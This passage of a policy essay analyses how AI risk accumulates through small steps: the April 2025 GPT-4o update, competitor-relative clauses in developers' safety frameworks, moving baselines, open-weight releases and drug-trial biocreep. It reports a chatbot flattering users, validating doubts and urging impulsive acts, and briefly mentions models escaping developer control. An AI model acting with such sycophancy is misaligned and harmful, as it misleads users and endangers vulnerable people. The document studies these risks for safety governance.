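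Tenenbaum and Raffman might say that a developer that planned to stop after the fifth release but stopped after the sixth did nothing irrational. This is convincing for a person who bears all the consequences. A developer has more reason to keep to its plan, because it profits from going on while others suffer most of the harm if it goes too far. Outsiders can also check whether it stopped at 55%, but not whether it privately intends to stop somewhere acceptable.

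The developer can still change its plan when it learns something new. Budolfson notes that the self-torturer may discover that the pain is not as bad as he expected, and that he should then be able to update his plan. Similarly, a developer might find good evidence that far fewer users act on the chatbot's encouragement than it had assumed. But it should not move the line just because the next model gives better medical answers and is only one point worse, since that would be an equally good reason for the seventh release and every release after it.

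## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: changes that passed one by one

The release committee in the ten-step series knows how often each model encourages a harmful plan. OpenAI had no comparable figure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

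OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account. Complaints started immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

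### The checks before launch

OpenAI had run its usual checks on the update. Its offline evaluations tested the model on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were mostly good. Its safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mainly with the harm a malicious user might do, but also covered some high-stakes questions, for example about suicide. In small A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new model to a few users and compared their ratings and habits with those of people using the current one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had built many candidate versions, and that one known internally as HH did best in these tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

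Experienced staff also talked to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI wrote that some testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but that they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team running the check had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The difference affects how much we should blame OpenAI, since going ahead after a specific warning is worse than going ahead after a vague one. On either account, OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

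OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks this was a natural mistake for researchers, who spend their careers improving measurable scores and learn to trust them over a hunch. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest error of the episode was letting the automated tests and A/B tests outweigh the testers' judgment. The A/B tests were especially poor evidence against the testers' worry. Some people will probably like a model more if it flatters them, so a good result was what one would expect if the testers were right.

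### How the changes may have combined

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The model's resulting behavior depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how heavily it weights each one. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of newer data and of memory, which is what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations.

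OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert suspects that the thumbs-up signal was also too easy to satisfy, so that the model learned easy ways to please users.

This could happen as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 10 points above a flattering one, and each of three proposed changes moves the scores 4 points in favour of flattery. With any one change, the frank answer still scores 6 points higher, so engineers who tested each change separately would see the frank answer ahead every time. With any two, it scores 2 points higher. With all three, the flattering answer scores 2 points higher, and training starts to favour it. Each change then makes a difference,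 because removing any one would give the frank answer the higher score again. Kagan's shoppers are in the same position on a day when they buy exactly 50 chickens.

We don't know that the real changes worked like this. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a simpler explanation, that the company had given too much weight to the conversations users liked. If that change was enough alone, the others may have been harmless. OpenAI's two accounts don't include results for the separate changes. The changes that "looked beneficial" did so on tests that didn't measure sycophancy, so each one may have made the model clearly more flattering without anybody checking.

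OpenAI already knew that a combination of changes can fail even if each change passes. Its normal practice is to test many small adjustments separately, combine them, and then evaluate the combined model. In April the combined model also passed, but OpenAI had no test for the relevant harm, which was excessive flattery. Checking the finished model for flattery requires only that model and a suitable test, whereas finding out which of ten changes interact could mean training up to 1,024 versions of the model, one for every possible combination.

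### Interaction and accumulation

Changes interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. They accumulate when the total is just that sum, as in the ten-step series. A developer that compares its new model with the last one can catch an interaction between changes in the same update, because the whole effect arrives at once. But that comparison can miss effects that accumulate slowly over many releases.

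The April update made a large difference by itself, so we can fault it in the ordinary way, and the puzzle about harm that arises only in aggregate doesn't apply to it. The case resembles that puzzle only if we treat the individual changes to training as the contributions and the release as their total.

OpenAI also found out quickly, and Lambert puts the whole episode at about three and a half days. Users noticed because they could compare Friday's chatbot with the one they had used earlier that week. If OpenAI had made the same shift over fifty weekly updates, users would have had nothing so recent to compare it with. The A/B tests might even have encouraged the drift by favouring a slightly more flattering model each week. It is unclear how strong this pressure would be. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people liked a chatbot slightly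 less when the researchers instructed it to be more sycophantic than usual.

Part of what happened in 2025 does look like drift. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated only from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But GG was also better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further. OpenAI told users that they now had a version with "more balanced behavior". That was accurate compared with HH, but not necessarily compared with the chatbot they had used in February.

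OpenAI reversed the large step, HH, and kept the smaller one before it, GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases suggest that removing HH was not enough to make ChatGPT safe for vulnerable people, though they don't establish what GG in particular did or that the chatbot caused each crisis.

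### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so it also promised to tell users about small updates and their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had also said it would change how it uses feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

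Under these rules, the testers' doubts could well have stopped HH. The rules would help less with a series of small changes, because OpenAI applies them to one launch at a time. Its published comparisons have the same limitation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, compares each new model with the latest version of its predecessor, which may have changed since it first came out. Two months later, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared the default model of 3 October with the version of 15 August. Such comparisons could catch another update like HH, but probably not a gradual change over many updates.

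OpenAI also faced commercial pressure in the other direction. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This kind of pressure gives a company a reason to accept slightly more flattery in the next update, and perhaps to increase it again in the one after that.

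### Whether flattery has risen or fallen since

OpenAI's own figures show a large fall in sycophancy from GPT-4o to GPT-5. On its offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so we would expect it to do well on similar tests. The report also gives no score for the 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came before the updates Altman complained about, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-5 flatters people less than that version did.

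Outside researchers have also found an improvement, though a less complete one. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas, found that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was less sycophantic than GPT-4o but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. *PersistBench* (2026) tested models with access to stored memories about the user. GPT-4o gave sycophantic answers in 69.5% of cases and the later GPT-5.2 in 36%, but when the researchers gave GPT-5.2 three tries at each case, it gave at least one sycophantic answer in 59%. By October 2026 OpenAI had retired GPT-4o and faced at least 13 lawsuits over it, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The same article reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found the newer GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce beliefs that may be delusional.

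Google's Gemini models became more sycophantic and then less so. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave three generations of Gemini 350 prompts designed to invite flattery or false agreement, and scored the answers from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic. When the models had no special instructions to be honest, the average score rose from 1.90 in the first of these generations to 2.64 in the second. Across all the conditions he tested, the best model of the third generation scored 1.42, almost the same as the 1.43 of a model from the first. It was clearly better than its immediate predecessors but no better than the older model. Keough worked alone and used a Gemini model as the judge, so the exact scores should be read with some caution.

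He also found that whether the model refused or complied explained only 29% of the variation in how sycophantic its answers were. A developer that recorded only refusal or compliance would miss most of the change between models. A fixed target on a graded scale would be more useful, and Google seems to have one. БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a Bulgarian news report from November 2026, says that the newest Gemini falls short of the score that Google itself considers a sign of a well-balanced system.

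Anthropic has reported small improvements. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites the company's automated audit, which scores models from 1 to 10, with lower scores being better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, compared with 1.77 for its predecessor, Opus 5, over about 4,000 test investigations each. A lower score can still come with drawbacks. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more given to "wet blanket" answers, which discourage or lecture the user too much.

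Studies of many companies' models disagree about whether sycophancy is increasing. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages, each from a user leaning one way on a decision, to 54 models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. From 2024 onwards, sycophancy rose slightly with release date, but the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.136), and there may have been too few models to detect a slow increase. A Stanford study did find an increase, according to Губайловский's Russian news report from November 2026, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. The researchers took 50 well-known behaviours from published papers and tried the original prompts on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared, but three had become stronger, including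 the tendency to agree with the user.

Even a real increase in sycophancy would not prove that people were worse off. In Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment, 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot favoured whatever the person was already inclined to do, yet on average it moved people away from their initial inclination, apparently because it also told them things they hadn't considered. More sycophancy weakened this effect. The decisions were short tasks, however, and we can learn little from them about someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day.

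Better records of the trend need not cost much. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes fixed public tests that researchers can run on every new model for a few dollars each. It found that whether a model holds its position under pressure depends on the model's generation. But results can go out of date between releases. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that GPT-5, tested through OpenAI's developer interface in October 2025, behaved in the opposite way to what another team had found in August. Either OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name, or the test was unstable.

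## Judging a model against what competitors have already released

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update against its own existing model, but a developer can also compare a new model with what its rivals have released. It may then decide that a dangerous model adds little risk, because people can already get something just as dangerous elsewhere. George the chemist has the same excuse for taking the weapons job. If companies use each other's models as baselines, many small increases in risk may accumulate across the industry, even if no single company is responsible for more than a few.

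### Clauses about competitors

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models, some only by implication.

| Developer and version | What it compares its model with | What the comparison can change |
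|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A developer that has passed a capability threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards Anthropic requires |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar abilities and weaker security | The level of security |
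| Meta, February 2025 | What would happen without this particular model | Whether the model counts as critical |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | How dangerous Microsoft judges the model to be |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model crosses a threshold |

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon use the comparison to help decide whether a model is dangerous, though Amazon's inclusion here is doubtful because its framework mentions internet search but not rival models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use it later, to decide how well to protect a model. At Anthropic and OpenAI, this can happen after the model has crossed a threshold.

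In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. It broadened this exception in October 2024. Under the policy as of May 2025, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI and press the US government to regulate.

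OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unprotected model could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk". Before lowering its own safeguards in response, it must rigorously confirm that the rival has released or developed such a model, judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Anthropic also promised to stay more conservative than the other developer, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies belong. The clause that Williams and colleagues reprint does not include that promise.

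Under Meta's clause, a model counts as dangerous only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Two developers with equally dangerous models could therefore each pass the test by pointing to the other, as in the problem of the two gunmen. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

### The versions now in force

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped the pledge partly because one executive thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic no longer promises to pause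 if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Anthropic plans to take some measures regardless of what its rivals do, such as maintaining its existing protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons. It recommends stricter measures to the whole industry, but commits to them itself only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. Previously, Anthropic promised its full safeguards by default, with an exception if a rival lacked them.

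Anthropic describes its earlier policy as limiting absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did. This is true of the main rule, but it leaves out the exception the company had included since 2024.

The reason for the exception has also changed. In 2025 Anthropic argued that lowering its safeguards would add little risk. It now argues that pausing while competitors continue could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and more responsible ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. The new argument could justify a release that adds a lot of risk, as long as the alternative is worse. It also depends on the developer being more responsible than the rivals that would overtake it, and most developers probably believe they are.

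The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new commitments sceptically. He takes them to mean that Anthropic plans to at least match any strong safeguards its competitors have, but will not delay a release if it makes a considerable effort and fails.

OpenAI's April 2025 clause seems to have lasted longer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update when it announced that the Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI has also shown that a company can hold back a model without waiting for its rivals. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

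### Whether one more dangerous model adds little

To rely on a competitor clause, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues think all three are very hard to establish. Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models. Rivals may exaggerate what their models can do or keep some of their safeguards secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have cooperated on evaluations, which could help, but such cooperation is not yet routine.

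These errors are unlikely to cancel out. Safeguards take time and money, so a company has an incentive to believe whatever would justify skipping them. It will be tempted to overestimate how capable a rival's model is and underestimate the rival's safeguards, and both mistakes favour relaxing its own safeguards.

Even if the company gets the facts right, Williams and colleagues argue that the total risk from deliberate misuse stays the same only if three conditions hold. Criminals must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no advantage from having both models. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

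In one example, a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon. He may never have heard of the most dangerous model, so he uses a better-known one. If the developer of the better-known model lowers its safeguards, the terrorist's chances improve, even though a more dangerous model was already available. Switching to the more dangerous model can also be hard if it is open-weight, because he would have to find the computing power to run it.

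These conditions are most plausible for well-funded experts, who can find and run any model they like. But the High threshold in OpenAI's framework concerns people with only a basic technical background, who are probably the least likely to know which model is most dangerous or how to set it up. The excuse is therefore weakest for the people the threshold is about.

The case for judging a model against competitors' releases is even weaker for accidents, where a model causes harm by behaving in ways its developer did not intend. A chatbot that gives bad health advice or encourages suicide harms its own users, so the number of people harmed grows with the number of users. Suppose a small company's chatbot receives 10,000 harmful plans a year and encourages 60% of them, while a large company's receives a million and encourages 50%. If the large company lets its rate rise to 60%, its chatbot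 is no more likely than the small company's to encourage any given plan. But it now encourages 100,000 more plans a year than before, while the small company's encourages 6,000 in total.

Autonomy risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control, may add up in the same way. If one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second with the same independent chance brings the total to almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might do more damage together than separately, for example by exchanging code.

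Courts don't always accept "it would have happened anyway" as an excuse either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines in turn, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Whichever mine is removed, the other four would still have made the worker ill, so no mine would be liable under the usual "but-for" test of causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Some jurisdictions drop this test when several parties contribute to a harm, and would hold each mine liable for failing to protect its workers.

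A similar rule might apply to AI developers if, say, several models contributed to fake intimate images of the same person. Somebody would still have to show that each model played a part, just as Petersson requires for each fishing crew. A company that had recognised a risk and then weakened its safeguards would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

### How much the third developer adds

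Only a few companies, perhaps three to ten, build the most advanced models. If they all contributed equally and independently to a risk of catastrophe, each would be responsible for between a tenth and a third of it. Even a tenth of an unacceptable risk may well be unacceptable. If ten companies each contribute one percentage point to a 10% chance of human extinction, the total risk is still intolerable.

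However, the risk that one developer adds can be much smaller than its equal share. Suppose each developer has an independent 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first one built has only a 10% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it prevents any later catastrophe. With two developers, there is a 96% chance that somebody builds such a system, so the risk of catastrophe is 0.9 × 96%, or 86.4%. With three, that chance rises to 99.2% and the risk to 89.28%, so the third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points.

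| Developers | Chance that somebody builds the system | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The model is crude, but it shows the problem with relying on marginal risk alone. Because the three developers are identical, each can call itself the third and say that dropping out would reduce the risk by only 2.88 points. If all three dropped out, the whole 89.28% risk would disappear. Their separate reductions add up to only 8.64 points, so more than 80 points are attributed to no developer. The same problem arises when a harm has more than enough causes, and it led Parfit to judge acts as members of a set.

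The third developer adds little risk only because the other two are so dangerous. If each developer instead had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, two developers would create a risk of 1.99% and three a risk of about 2.97%. The third would then add about 0.98 percentage points, which is nearly an equal share of the total. When risks are independent, the presence of other developers greatly reduces the risk that one more adds only if disaster is already close to certain, and it makes little difference at lower levels of risk. A laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic therefore cannot excuse itself by pointing to another laboratory that is equally careless.

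The discount can be large even at low levels of risk if the developers' failures are correlated. Suppose they all use the same safety method, which has a 1% chance of failing for everyone. The risk is then 1% whether there is one developer or ten, so the third adds nothing. But a new competitor may also push the others to hurry, and its contribution then includes the extra risks they take. A developer that wants to use this arithmetic as an excuse therefore has to know how the risks are correlated and how its rivals will react.

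### A baseline that moves

Even if each developer measured its marginal risk perfectly, total risk could keep rising. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that with post-AI baselines, which compare a new model with those already available, every model may look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Small increases that each stay below a developer's limit can compound, and one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everyone.

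Two companies could produce the ten-step series by taking turns releasing models. Suppose both have a rule against releasing anything more than two points worse than the most harmful model already available. Neither breaks this rule, and each can say that it went only one point further than its rival. A fixed baseline would have stopped them at 53%, just as it stops a single developer.

The rule allows even faster increases than this, because the two-point tolerance applies to each release. Two companies that each release one model a month and use the full tolerance can raise the rate by four points a month, and ten companies can raise it by twenty. A company could also pass a stricter test without slowing down by dividing one large change into several smaller releases.

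A post-AI baseline also rises more easily than it falls. It includes the most dangerous models available, so it rises as soon as anyone releases a more dangerous one, and a safer new model does not lower it while the more dangerous one remains in use. The competitor clauses use what already exists to justify accepting more danger, but European transport regulators use it to rule out any increase. Williams and colleagues describe the regulators' principle, known by its French initials, GAMAB, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Applied to the ten-step series, this principle would block the first successor if tests were good enough to detect a one-point difference.

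The wording of a limit matters as well. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give an example of a limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. If each system may add a hundredth of a point, a hundred systems could all comply and together add a full point. UK nuclear regulators also set a limit per plant, treating a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable if it exceeds 1 in 10,000 per year. This doesn't cap the total across all plants either, but a new plant can't get a higher limit by pointing to the risk from an old one.

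A developer that uses a moving baseline also affects what its rivals will do next. Suppose a company's release adds one point of risk, and four rivals then use it to justify adding one point each. If they would not have done so otherwise, the release has led to an increase of five points, but the company counts only one in its own calculation of marginal risk. OpenAI's promise to announce any lowering of its safeguards has the same side effect, because outsiders can use the announcement to check the decision, but every rival also learns from it that the baseline has moved. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but that limit drops whenever the other developer becomes less protective.

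The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers might be unable to keep to a fixed baseline if others went ahead with weaker safeguards, and that threats change over time, partly for reasons unrelated to AI. It suggests that developers could instead commit to standards at least as strict as those of the current ecosystem, and share enough information about their safeguards to make this workable. If everyone kept this commitment, nobody would be the first to lower standards. But it gives little protection against a company that never made the commitment, since that company's weaker safeguards become part of the ecosystem.

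A developer can use a fixed baseline for one purpose and a moving baseline for another. Anthropic's current policy defines its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Rivals' later releases therefore can't make a model look less dangerous by this measure, but they can still affect what Anthropic does once a model crosses the threshold. A fixed baseline at least leaves a record of how much danger the company has accepted, which a moving one would hide.

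### Open-weight releases

The claim that a capability is already available is most convincing when the competitor's model is open-weight, because nobody can withdraw it. For the same reason, an open-weight release permanently raises the baseline for judging later models. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) accept that comparing a new model with others can help estimate its marginal risk. But they call it a "slippery slope" to decide on each new open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one. With more models coming out every year, they think total risk could easily grow exponentially under such a baseline.

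Raman and colleagues advise developers to identify at least "substantial" increases in risk, defined as increases greater than detectable ones. This would stop a series of releases that each add a little risk only if developers kept to a fixed baseline, because each increase might be too small to detect alone. They also recommend a wide margin of safety for open-weight models, such as a threshold set halfway to the ability of a human expert.

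A developer can combine different comparisons, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Because anyone would be able to download the model and retrain it, OpenAI's researchers first tried to retrain it themselves to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They then compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold, and with other developers' open-weight models. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3. It may have been slightly better at biology than the other open-weight models, but OpenAI judged that it did not substantially advance what such models could do.

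The comparison with o3 gave OpenAI some evidence that gpt-oss was below a fixed line. The comparison with other open-weight models showed only that any step beyond them was small, which would also be true of every release in a harmful series. After August 2025, any developer could include gpt-oss in its own baseline and go slightly further. It is hard to tell how many have done so. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and models.

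The framework that the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI developed together also uses a moving baseline. It recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. An open-weight model that matches the best closed models today would call for standard testing. If closed models keep improving, an equally capable open-weight model released two years from now might need only the lighter measures, even though it could help a criminal just as much. That would be reasonable if defences had improved in the meantime, but a gap between open and closed models is not evidence that they have.

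Tse and colleagues supplement comparisons with red lines, which are outcomes they consider unacceptable, and recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses one. They recognise that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

Developers can also start with a release they can reverse. The developer of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, first had vetted security partners test it, then gave wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If testers had found a problem before then, the developer could still have withdrawn the model. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so a mistake in estimating marginal risk becomes permanent.

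### The case for marginal risk

Marginal risk is still a useful measure, and it is easier to estimate than absolute risk. Researchers can give one group a new model and another group only a search engine, and measure how much better the first group does at a dangerous task. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of absolute risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for release decisions, and recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

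It also seems unfair to blame a model for information that anyone can find. If a chatbot explains what is in every chemistry textbook, its developer has not given a criminal anything new. The Frontier Model Forum therefore thinks safety frameworks are most useful for models that do more than offer a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. Without some such comparison, a developer would have to treat almost any knowledgeable model as dangerous.

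Comparing a model with those of competitors is perhaps most justified for security. Google DeepMind says that it may lower the protection of a model's weights against theft if the model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. A thief gains little by stealing a model if he can legally download one that is about as capable. In other cases, people may not know about the alternatives or may find it hard to switch, but this matters less here, since anyone able to break into Google can presumably find and run an open-weight model.

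Even for misuse, safeguards that only one company adopts can impose real burdens and bring small benefits. If a criminal would turn to an equally good model, a strict filter on one company's chatbot mainly inconveniences honest users, such as biology students whose questions it refuses. Williams and colleagues agree that scaling back safeguards in such a case is intuitively reasonable. But they object that the conditions often don't hold, and that the rule erodes standards when many companies follow it.

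So a developer can be right that its own release adds little and still be at fault for the policy it follows, like the developer in the ten-step series that released any model not noticeably worse than the last. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest, because no company can reduce the total alone.

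### How people act when they are unlikely to be decisive

The economists Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech tested whether people behave worse when their own choice probably won't matter. They offered each participant money to agree to the killing of a mouse. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, knowing that eight mice would die if any member agreed. Significantly more people agreed in the groups. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment involving charity instead of mice, and the effect grew when they repeated it. Participants' beliefs about how likely they were to be decisive explained much of the difference.

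The result doesn't prove that people were making excuses, because a participant who followed Kagan's formula would also have been more willing to take the money in a group. Suppose each of the other seven members has an even chance of refusing. The chance that all seven refuse is then 1 in 128, and an eighth person who agrees causes the eight deaths only in that case. The expected harm of agreeing is 8/128, or a sixteenth of a mouse, compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone.

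But many more mice die under this arrangement. If each person has an even chance of refusing, half the mice survive when people decide alone. In a group of eight, everyone refuses only once in 256 times, so more than 99% of the mice die, even if people in groups are no more willing to agree than people on their own. People in groups are in fact more willing, which raises the death rate further.

Publishing a dangerous open-weight model has a similar structure, because one developer is enough to make the capability available to everyone. If eight developers could each publish such a model, and each thinks one of the others probably will, each has less reason to hold back, and the model is very likely to come out. But AI companies differ from the participants in ways that should help. They decide one after another, can watch what their rivals do, and can negotiate before anyone publishes. A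 company that knows its rivals are holding back has good reason to think its own choice will be decisive, and it can't excuse a release by saying that a rival would have published anyway.

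## Drug trials that compare each new drug with the last one

Drug regulators faced the problem of moving baselines long before AI developers did. When a treatment already saves lives, giving patients a placebo instead is generally unethical, so companies test new drugs against existing ones. Often the new drug doesn't have to be better, and regulators may accept one that works slightly less well if it is safer or easier to take.

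Researchers test such a drug in a non-inferiority trial. They first set a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept. Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, explain that the new drug passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference (roughly, the range of differences that fit the data) is on the acceptable side of this margin. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, and the new drug's cure rate is 1 point lower than the old one's. The drug passes if the interval runs from 4 points worse to 2 points better, but fails if it runs from 7 points worse to 5 points better, because the drug could then be more than 5 points worse.

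The new drug's maker therefore bears the burden of proof, and a small trial makes the drug less likely to pass because the confidence interval is wide. An AI developer that releases every model unless its tests find a statistically significant decline has the opposite incentive, because a test with fewer questions is less likely to detect one.

### How small losses add up

Suppose drug A's cure rate is 20 percentage points higher than a placebo's. Drug B passes a trial against A despite being 5 points worse, C passes against B in the same way, and so on. After four passes, drug E may be no better than the placebo, even though every trial reached a correct conclusion. If each trial allows a new drug to be worse by up to a margin M, k passes allow a total loss of up to kM. Statisticians call this gradual decline biocreep.

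The actual loss will usually be much smaller than kM, because a drug that is worse by almost the full margin rarely passes. If a trial is large enough for an equally good drug to pass 80% of the time, a drug that is half a margin worse passes about 29% of the time, and one that is a full margin worse passes only 2.5% of the time. Losing all 20 points in half-margin steps would take eight passes in a row, and the probability of that is about 1 in 20,000 if companies try only one drug at each step. But companies can try many drugs at each step, and only those that pass join the chain.

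Researchers can also set the margin as a proportion, so that a new drug must keep at least half of the old one's effect. The minimum advantage over placebo then falls from 20 points to 10, then 5, then 2.5. It never reaches zero, but it soon becomes too small to be worth much.

### Simulated chains of trials

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, used simulations to find out how often biocreep would occur. Each simulated series consisted of a trial of one drug against a placebo, then ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs. The first drug was clearly effective, since patients on the placebo had the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Each new drug had to keep at least half of its comparator's effect. The researchers ran 1,000 series for each combination of assumptions and counted how many included the approval of an ineffective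 drug (that ratio was 1.10 or lower) or a harmful one (the ratio was below 1).

The table gives the highest rates they found under any assumptions about how good the new drugs were.

| Assumption about the existing drugs | Series approving an ineffective drug | Series approving a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
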